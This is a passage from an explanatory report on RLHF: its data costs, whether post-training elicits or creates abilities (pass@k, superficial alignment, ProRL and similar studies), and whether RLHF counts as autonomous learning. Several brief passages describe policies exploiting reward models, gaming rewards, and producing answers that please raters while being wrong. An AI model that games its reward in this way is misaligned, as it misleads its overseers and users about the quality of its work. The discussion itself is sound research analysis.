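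Information about spending is also limited. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with data typically delivered weekly over six weeks. Much of the early data may be too poor to use, and companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. Many new projects avoid the expense by using AI feedback or an existing reward model.

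Lambert adds that, apart from preferences, companies now pay people mainly to write requests for training and to create tasks at the limit of what models can do. The former bankers who worked for OpenAI did this kind of work. People almost certainly make a smaller share of all comparisons than they did in 2022, and more of their work consists of setting tasks and standards. Whether they work fewer hours in total is less clear, because a hard problem or a good rubric takes much longer to write than a comparison takes to make, but a developer can use it thousands of times.

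Models are also taking over some of this newer work, as they did with Anthropic's provocative requests, Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, and DeepSeek's tests.

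## Does RLHF make a model more capable, or only easier to use?

Post-training can improve a model's answers in two ways. Elicitation makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, while creation gives it an ability it didn't have. Li and Liu separate them by what they call accessible support, the set of outputs a model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts. Elicitation makes some of those outputs more likely, and creation enlarges the set. Without the limit on attempts, almost nothing would count as new, since a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability.

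The definition suggests a test, which is to give the base model many attempts at a problem that the trained model solves. If the base model succeeds once in 50 attempts, training has made a rare success common. If it never succeeds in thousands of attempts, training has probably added a capability.

Eliciting abilities a model already has can still matter a great deal to users. A parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a child sees one answer, and couldn't pick out the right one if the model gave 50.

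### InstructGPT and GPT-4, before and after

The main before-and-after measurements of RLHF date from 2022 and 2023. Few newer results isolate its effect as clearly, because later models mix so many kinds of training.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, though both models have 175 billion parameters. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. But when the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, raters preferred the large InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this part of RLHF's advantage came from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had.

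One of the team's examples shows the same thing on a small scale. The researchers asked both models what a list in a short computer program was for. GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options instead of an answer, though it did answer in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably, although its explanation here wasn't quite correct.

InstructGPT's training also took little computation compared with GPT-3's pretraining, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. For the largest version of InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% as much as pretraining. With so little additional training, the model is unlikely to have learned whole new subjects, though it could still have gained new abilities.

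The results on standard tests were mixed. The table compares GPT-3 with two versions of InstructGPT, one trained with RLHF alone and one that also continued training on ordinary pretraining text. All three models have 175 billion parameters, and each prompt included a few worked examples. The scales differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF and pretraining text |
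|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Inferences from a passage (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The losses under RLHF alone are the "alignment tax" that the team reduced by adding pretraining text. The gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the best candidate for an improvement that a prompt couldn't bring out. When the researchers told GPT-3 to research each answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the share of true answers rose from 28% to 57%, but only 23% were both true and informative. But the test used just one answer to each question, taking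 the most likely token at every step, so it can't show how often GPT-3 would have given a true and informative answer over many attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a more direct comparison. The company gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the RLHF version. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Each prompt contained worked examples with explanations, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give and so removed much of the RLHF version's advantage in ease of use. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

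The averages were nearly identical, but the effect of RLHF varied widely between exams. It raised 13 scores and lowered 15. Chemistry rose from 58% to 72% and microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%, but these changes could be due to chance, because they amount to only eight questions in chemistry and four in microeconomics. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop on the medical exam, from 77.9% to 74.7%, which amounts to about 35 of 1,080 questions. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers, because a model that follows instructions would have had an unfair advantage.

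A better base model made far more difference than RLHF. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored between 81% and 90% on the three parts of a sample American medical licensing exam, compared with 55% to 61% for ChatGPT in an earlier study. ChatGPT had also been through RLHF, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably GPT-4's larger scale.

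Among newer models, DeepSeek's R1 comes closest to providing a comparison. Its mathematics score hardly changed during the training stage that added preference rewards.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, proposed a general explanation for such results, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, meaning here training a model to serve users, then teaches it which style and format to use. In support, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples, and the resulting model followed instructions well.

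*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of support. Developers can adapt a model by training a set of added parameters less than 1% of its size. Sometimes a carefully designed prompt is enough to make a base model follow instructions without further training.

Critics replied that post-training changes more than style. If a base model already had the ability to do a task, its score should level off after a little fine-tuning, but on many tasks the score keeps improving as training continues. Other researchers retrained only a model's last layer, expecting this to reveal abilities already present in the rest of the network. This wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning problems.

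Lambert accepts the elicitation view but rejects the word "superficial". Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post from the time of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains more speed from aerodynamics and other changes during the year than from the new chassis. Similarly, developers raised the average score of a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 with almost no change to its pretraining. Lambert thinks a thousand examples can change how a model chats but do much less for harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can change how a model reasons, and it beats supervised training on millions of worked solutions. Lambert takes this as evidence that the ability was latent in the base model, but concedes that post-training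 can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Part of the trouble is that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "abilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a quantity they call task complexity:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, using model θ

Here, a program can be a prompt, training examples or added parameters, together with the code to apply them. The hypothesis is then that, with a base model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

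The programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three base models initially solved between 3% and 30%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 90 words of plain text) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%.

Post-training made the programs even shorter. As a base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference to the score.

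This restatement answers some of the critics' objections. A task may require little information for a good score but much more for an excellent one, so continued improvement doesn't refute the hypothesis. Retraining the last layer was inefficient, since other programs were shorter and more accurate.

But post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. This may not be a general gain in ability, because the post-training data included GSM8K's practice problems. Post-training also included several kinds of training besides RLHF.

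The new definition has two weaknesses of its own. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, so no single result could refute the hypothesis. They also measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. A safe's six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, but a person who doesn't know it may need a million attempts. Reinforcement learning might likewise need a long search to find a short program.

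### Counting attempts

Researchers have studied that search mostly in RLVR, a different method from RLHF. The program that checks answers in RLVR can easily mark thousands of them, so researchers can measure what a base model achieves over many attempts.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

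Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 2% of the time and the other 1%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60% on the easier problem but lowers it to 0% on the harder one. The table shows the model's average pass@k before and after training.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 8 | 11% | 50% |
| 32 | 38% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

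With one attempt, the trained model is 20 times as good as the base model. But it can never do better than 50%, because it no longer produces any correct solutions to the harder problem. The base model overtakes it at 48 attempts.

In a real experiment, researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@8 from a sample. They might draw 64 answers, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random eight of the 64 would include at least one correct answer. If two of the 64 are correct, the estimate is 24%.

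In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when it was large. The researchers also measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. They argue that a model's reasoning ability after RLVR comes from the base model and can't exceed it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

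A high pass@k can be misleading when the answer is easy to guess. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Researchers therefore have to read a sample of the base model's correct answers to check that the reasoning is valid, as Yue and colleagues did.

An average pass@k score can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. If training makes three problems solvable for the first time and four others unsolvable, pass@k falls at large k even though the model has gained some capability. Researchers need to compare the models problem by problem to detect such gains.

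### Evidence for new abilities

ProRL, a 2025 experiment by researchers at NVIDIA, continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and included unfamiliar types of reasoning tasks. On some tasks, the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded every time. This fits the definition of creation. It suggests that ordinary training runs may be too short, or their problems too familiar, to show the same effect.

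The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RLVR to each copy. With the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The RLVR training used no worked solutions, only checks of whether the model's final answers were right.

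Reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to these early copies. It raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a model that has already been trained on solutions to the same questions refines those solutions and stops exploring. If so, some of the narrowing that others attribute to reinforcement learning comes from the usual order of training.

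These results don't directly contradict those of Yue and colleagues. In the example with two problems, the trained model is still ahead at 32 attempts and falls behind only with more attempts. Some runs on the earliest copies also failed to improve, and direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder mathematics. On that harder mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning more than making the model four times as large.

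A model that uses tools could gain in another way, by learning to combine information from several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with questions such as the nationality of a film's director. The model has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so one search per attempt isn't enough, however many attempts it gets. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions. They then counted how many of 100 new questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

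The original model solved 77 questions, the version trained with reinforcement learning 81, and the fine-tuned version 73. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the model can do, but the evidence is weak, because a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time if each of those six questions were equally likely to change in either direction. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the reinforcement learning version gained three and lost three.

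The evidence is stronger for the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version couldn't, while the fine-tuned version solved only one that the other couldn't. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the starting model had already been instruction-trained, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

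Researchers have more control with chess because they can choose everything a model learns from. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial examples of chess reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred, while on hard ones it raised the probability of correct moves that model had almost never chosen.

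### What the base model can already reach

Several researchers now argue that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes checking before training whether the base model ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately.

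If a model knows every step of a problem and can combine them, reinforcement learning mainly makes it produce solutions more often. Qu puts the crossover results of Yue and colleagues in this category. If the model knows every step but can't combine them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

Qu cites a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

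Qu's own experiment shows when this works. It used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, and the model earned a reward only if every step was correct.

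Qu gave small language models different amounts of practice before reinforcement learning, then tested them on 150 new problems. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model and earlier practice | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, one operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, both operations separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
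| Gemma 3 1B, both operations separately | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, both operations and 100 combinations | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, both operations and 300 combinations | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

Qwen3 could do each operation perfectly, but at first it learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it had no successes to reinforce. Training on a hundred examples of combined operations led to a few successes, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

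Gemma had the same scores as Qwen3 before training but improved greatly. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those rare successes seem to have been enough to start the improvement.

Gemma's result also shows why the two sides can describe the same experiment differently. The model had already produced a few correct combinations in roughly 128,000 attempts, so its training looks like elicitation. But on the new problems, it went from no successes in 64 attempts to solving half of the problems, which looks like creation. Which description fits depends on how many attempts count as realistic, and no definition specifies that number.

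Li and Liu would look at how the training produced its candidate answers. If the model already produces a complete solution occasionally, they call training that makes it more frequent "elicitation", however large the gain in test scores. They use "creation" only for training that reaches answers ordinary sampling can't, for example by searching through partial solutions, rewarding useful intermediate steps or using tools. In those cases they credit the whole system, not the reward alone. By the same reasoning, supervised fine-tuning can create abilities if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search.

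Qu's experiment used very small models and an artificial task, and its measure of separate skills was imperfect. Some models used the second operation correctly within a sequence but almost always failed when asked to do it alone. Qu therefore doesn't claim that testing separate skills improves predictions beyond what pass@k gives.

### What each side can concede

The results from ProRL and the experiments on combined skills are hard to explain unless reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that the base model fails in any reasonable number of attempts. Defenders of elicitation would now have to concede this. The claim that the base model sets a fixed limit is truer of common training recipes than of reinforcement learning in general.

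People who believe reinforcement learning creates new capabilities would have to concede that it needs an occasional success to start from, that many benchmark gains are gains in reliability, and that much depends on pretraining. Shen and colleagues could predict a chess model's performance after reinforcement learning from how well it had learned to predict moves in pretraining.

Little of this evidence comes from RLHF itself. Pass@k has no exact equivalent there, because no program can check which letter of condolence is best. The closest is best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers. Reinforcement learning did poorly against best-of-n in WebGPT, as we would expect if the model could already produce good answers without it.

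Human feedback can produce new abilities in other settings, as it did when Hopper, the simulated robot, learned to do a backflip. But Hopper had no pretrained behaviour, whereas a language model starts with a huge range of it. RLHF usually trains the language model briefly, with a penalty for moving too far from that starting behaviour. What the model can learn also depends on whether raters can tell a correct argument from a persuasive mistake.

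For language models, then, the evidence suggests that RLHF mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and easier to use. The gain in truthful answers on TruthfulQA may be an exception. RLHF can also weaken some abilities, as the translation scores show.

### Why new proofs don't settle the question

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs don't establish that post-training creates new abilities, even though the models could not have copied them from the web. A new proof may consist of steps that the base model could already write, in an order that it would produce only once in a billion attempts.

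A model that proves a theorem may also owe its success to pretraining, several kinds of post-training, or a long search for the proof, and the result alone doesn't show which of these contributed. Li and Liu likewise consider improved test scores insufficient evidence that a model can do anything new.

RLHF is especially unlikely to have produced the advance, because few raters could judge such a proof. Proof-checking software can provide a reliable reward in RLVR and pick out the one correct attempt among thousands during a search. To find out what RLHF contributes, a developer would have to compare what two versions of a model can prove, one with preference training and one without, given the same search time, tools and proof checker.

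## Is it accurate to call RLHF autonomous learning?

Specialists seldom call RLHF "autonomous learning", and those who use the term usually mean something that RLHF lacks. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses it for agents that "learn for themselves through direct interaction with their environment", and says that RLHF drew the field away from this. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), from Sutton's research institute, Amii, makes the same contrast and uses "learn autonomously" to mean going beyond human data.

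In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI systems leave learning to human experts. Their main example is a language model that goes through pretraining and then RLHF, in an order its developers fixed in advance.

Companies sometimes describe RLHF in terms that suggest autonomous learning. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, writes in *What is RLHF?* that the method uses human feedback to help models "self-learn more efficiently". The same page explains that people write the example answers and rate the model's attempts, and it advertises a service for collecting those ratings. DeepSeek wrote that a model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", but it was describing R1's training with program-checked rewards. The press tends to use such words for alternatives to RLHF. For example, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts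 his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the goal of Silver's new company as "self-learning AI".

Critics talk about autonomy more than developers of RLHF do. Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* (2026) introduces AI as "branded as autonomous and self-sustaining", without naming a company that brands it that way. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* opposes a "prevailing narrative" of systems that learn independently of people, and also attributes it to no one. Developers don't commonly make this claim about RLHF, though many users may well have this impression of AI.

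### Five questions about autonomy

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous". In robotics, it can mean that a robot practises with little human help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts rewards and goals, demonstrations, and resets as forms of human supervision. In a reset, someone returns the robot to its starting point, for instance after a fall. RLHF needs no resets because each request starts afresh, but it uses rewards based on human choices and, usually, human demonstrations.

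Dupoux and colleagues set a much higher standard for autonomy. A system that met it would find its own training data, decide when to observe and when to act, monitor its own progress and keep learning while in use. Even the best game-playing programs fall short, because engineers decide in advance how these programs learn.

The table divides the term into five narrower questions. It compares RLHF with three other ways of training language models and with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself.

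| Method | Who sets the goal? | Who produces the behaviour that is tried? | What supplies the reward? | Where does the underlying ability come from? | Can learning continue without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People who write or choose the examples | People, or another model | Nothing; the model copies examples | Mostly pretraining on human text | No, it needs new examples |
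| RLHF | Raters and the people who instruct them | The policy | A model trained on human choices | Mostly pretraining | Until the policy exploits the reward model |
| AI feedback | People who write the principles | The policy | Another model's judgements | Mostly pretraining | Until the policy exploits the judge |
| RLVR | People who choose the problems and the checker | The policy | A program that checks the result | Mostly pretraining, though long training may add some | While it has problems that it solves only sometimes |
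| AlphaZero | People who choose the game | The program, playing both sides | The rules of the game | Its own games | Yes, within that game |

RLHF is clearly autonomous on only one of these questions, because the policy writes the answers it learns from. It is partly autonomous on two others. A machine computes the reward, but it does so based on recorded human choices, and training can continue without people only for a limited time.

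*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that replacing the raters with a model does not remove human choices from the process, because people still write the principles. Wang and colleagues add that the policy is then trained toward one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

AlphaZero also depended on people, who wrote the program and gave it the rules of Go, but they didn't tell it which moves were good. A different team's program would probably have learned many of the same strong moves, because the rules determine who wins. In RLHF, a different group of raters can produce a noticeably different chatbot. For instance, raters on Reddit rewarded flippant jokes, while the raters behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF data penalised them.

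### The argument from hidden work

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, argues that AI companies deliberately hide the people their products depend on. Casilli's team has interviewed more than 4,000 data workers and done research in over 30 countries. Casilli told Democracy Now! that these workers train models, check their output and sometimes secretly do the machine's job themselves.

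These three kinds of work affect autonomy differently. If a person secretly does the job, the machine isn't doing it. In *The myth of automation*, an account of an interview with Casilli, Arets recalls the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine from 1770 with a person concealed inside. The comparison fits a chatbot whose replies come from a hidden worker, but not RLHF, because the raters have finished their work before the model answers a user. They influence its answers as a chess teacher influences a pupil's later games.

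*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* makes a broader argument using the term "heteromation", which it credits to Ekbia and Nardi. The word describes systems that look automatic but depend on a large, continuing and often invisible supply of human labour. Its examples include self-driving cars helped by remote operators and chatbots trained with RLHF. The article calls RLHF "inherently human" because ranking answers builds the raters' cultural biases and personal values into the model.

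The article cites Barnhart and colleagues in support, but their results on one kind of bias are evidence against its claim. Training on preference data barely changed the models' hidden associations with African American English. Movva and colleagues provide better support. They found patterns in rating data, such as a preference against uncertain answers, which also appears in reward models.

How well "heteromation" fits RLHF depends on the period considered. Nobody labelled anything during the last stage of InstructGPT's training. Over several years and several models, though, the human work continues, and OpenAI was still hiring people to compare ChatGPT's answers in 2026. Casilli told Arets that data work will remain necessary as long as companies develop AI, because they have to keep training systems, adapting them to customers' requirements and checking for errors. This seems likely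 for RLHF, since people's preferences and the uses of chatbots both change. But how much of the work people will do is unclear, and models have already taken over a good deal of the rating.

A 2023 article in Scientific American went further, arguing that ChatGPT can't compare or evaluate arguments on its own and prefers text similar to what people have told it is good. Progress since then has made the first claim outdated. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a language model agreed with people's choices between summaries about as often as people agreed with each other. The model had learned from human text, but human critics also learn that way.

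The number of workers is also a poor measure of autonomy. Hopper, the simulated robot, depended on one person for its goal as completely as InstructGPT depended on 40 contractors. Casilli estimates that more than 160 million people do data work, but that figure includes many kinds of online task besides rating.

Hidden human work is good evidence against the claim that RLHF needs no people. But to show that a system isn't autonomous, a critic has to say which human contribution matters and why. Otherwise, the same argument would count against AlphaZero, which needed programmers and chip designers.

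### A rater's taste and a win at Go

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, contrasts RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, which earned its reward by winning games of Go. He then imagines training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would look at two board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

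The Decoder's *ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* summarises how a program could earn high scores from a reward model but still lose games. People's feelings about a position may not reliably predict who will win, and the program can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The Decoder also writes that AlphaGo became superhuman without human intervention, which is truer of AlphaZero. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from games between strong human players, and only then improved by playing itself. That makes it a better comparison for Karpathy's purpose, because ChatGPT also began by imitating people, and the two differ in the reward that came afterwards.

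"Barely RL" is an exaggeration if it refers to the algorithm, since InstructGPT's policy learned by trial and error through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Karpathy objects to the source of the reward. His objection is strongest for tasks in fields such as medicine or mathematics, where an answer can please a rater and still be wrong. The success of a birthday poem or a letter of condolence depends largely on the reader's response, with no separate result to measure, like a win at Go. Even then, the rater usually doesn't know the person who will receive the letter.

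RLVR has made part of this criticism outdated. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that nobody had convincingly achieved "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain, meaning one without narrow rules like those of a game. Sixteen months later, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described RLVR as the major new stage that developers had added after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It credited most of the year's progress in capability to longer RLVR runs, which used up computing power that companies had intended for pretraining. The programmer Simon Willison quotes both the 2024 passage and the review.

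For some tasks, then, language models now have something like the objective reward of winning at Go. Karpathy's 2024 list of tasks without such a reward included summarising an article, answering an ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke and rewriting a program from Java into Python. A developer can check the rewritten program fairly well by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, but no program can check a joke that reliably. This is one reason RLVR has not replaced RLHF, and Lambert notes that reasoning models trained with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF.

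Karpathy has since become more doubtful about rewards in general. In The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he calls reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and suggests that people learn by much more efficient methods that nobody has yet worked out for machines. His doubts apply even to RLVR, where no rater supplies the reward. He still expects fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to keep growing.

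### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton also object to the source of the reward, but their criterion is whether the feedback reports what happened when someone used the model's output. Suppose an AI assistant invents a cake recipe. An expert could read the recipe and rate it, or a user could bake the cake, eat it and say whether it was good. A person supplies the feedback in both cases, but only the user reports how the recipe turned out.

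Silver and Sutton call an expert's rating of advice "prejudgement" and a user's report of the result a "grounded" reward. Grounded rewards can also come from exam results, heart rates or the strength of a new material. Ordinary RLHF relies on prejudgement, because raters usually score advice that nobody has followed. A chatbot user who returns to say that a repair worked gives grounded feedback, but a thumbs-up given right after reading the answer is closer to the expert's rating.

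"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that rating a system's outputs without seeing their consequences puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Raters who knew only the old strategies might well have marked the new ones down.

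This ceiling depends on what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. For example, raters trained Hopper to do a backflip without having to perform one themselves. A rater may also recognise a good new idea after seeing it, so Silver and Sutton go too far when they say that systems trained on human judgements can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Their argument is much stronger for ideas that take years to test or that look wrong at first.

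AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, illustrates the alternative in mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. Such software doesn't penalize a proof for being unfamiliar, so the mathematical proofs that AI models produced in 2026 also support Silver and Sutton on this point, to the extent that the models learned from it.

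In July 2026 Sutton told a conference in China that today's models mainly pass on human knowledge and have not reached truly autonomous intelligence, as Jin (2026) reported in Yicai's *The father of reinforcement learning*. One reason Sutton gave was that language models have no goals or reward signal. That describes pretraining, but RLHF and RLVR both use a reward. Sutton is more convincing in arguing that a system should keep generating new data as it improves, by interacting with the world itself.

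Silver and Sutton both now have a commercial interest in the contrast between human data and experience. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, whose agents are supposed to learn from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. These commercial interests don't make their argument wrong. However, general-purpose systems of this kind are still mostly a plan, and Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems which learned from experience did not move from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

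Silver and Sutton's plan also keeps people involved. If a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would turn their heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would gradually correct that network. They write that a small amount of human data could then support "a large amount of autonomous learning". So even in their view, learning can be autonomous when people set the goal and sometimes give feedback.

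### Practice without a rater present

RLHF has a better claim to the label under this looser standard, because the policy practises without anyone watching. The claim is stronger for the 2017 agents, which needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, according to *What is RLHF* by Toloka, a company that sells data labelling. It is weaker for InstructGPT, because people read about as many answers as the policy practised on. Contractors ranked four to nine answers per request, for a total of between 132,000 and 297,000, and the policy then wrote 256,000 in the reinforcement learning stage.

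However, even a small amount of feedback can determine the result. The 900 comparisons used to train the Hopper robot contain roughly 900 bits of information, about as much as a hundred letters of text, but they were enough to make it learn a backflip instead of a hop or a handstand. The amount of feedback affects the cost of training more than it affects who controls it.

It is also unclear how much the absence of a person proves about autonomy. A scanner can mark a multiple-choice exam without a teacher present, but the marks still depend on the teacher's answer key. A reward model does more than a scanner, because it scores new answers by generalising from the ones raters have judged. Sometimes it generalises in ways the raters would reject, such as by exaggerating their preference for long answers. The reward model therefore partly shapes the scores itself, but developers treat any departure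 from the raters' judgement as an error to correct.

Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since both provide the signal that the agent learns from. The comparison supports the case for autonomy, because Silver and Sutton use the term to mean learning from an environment. But a reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those that people rated, whereas the rules of Go still determine the winner correctly after a million games, however strange the play becomes. Developers using RLHF therefore eventually have to stop training or collect new ratings.

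A model trained with RLHF can produce better text than people would have written. Raters preferred the summaries by Stiennon and colleagues' model to those by ordinary Reddit users, which shows that the model wasn't simply copying the people in its training data, though not that it wrote better than a careful professional. Such a result is evidence of learning, but it doesn't show who directed the learning. A coach can train a runner to run faster than the coach ever could, and still decide what the runner trains for.

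### AlphaZero against hired players

A thought experiment from an online forum separates two kinds of human involvement. Suppose a company trains a version of AlphaZero by having it play every game against hired people, from complete beginners to experts, instead of against itself. The reward is still 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

This program would need people for every game it played. Their habits would also affect what it learned. If many players defended the corners badly, it would learn to attack there. But it wouldn't be imitating the players, following their advice or trying to please them, and it might beat them with moves that none of them had considered.

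The players would find it hard to teach the program anything on purpose. If they wanted it to open in a particular corner, they could lose deliberately whenever it did, but if the program already won 95% of its games, this would raise its average reward by only 0.05. A long-term habit, such as a cautious style, would be even harder to reward, because the players would have to decide during each game whether the program had been cautious enough. Raters in RLHF have a much easier task, because they can encourage caution by choosing the more cautious of two answers.

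RLHF is almost the reverse of this case. No raters were present in the last stage of InstructGPT's training, but their preferences determined the reward, whereas the hired players are always present and their preferences make almost no difference. InstructGPT's last stage is more autonomous if autonomy means working without people, but the hired players' opponent is more autonomous if it means that people's opinions don't decide what counts as good. Silver and Sutton's argument is about people's opinions, and the argument from hidden work is about the need for people, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

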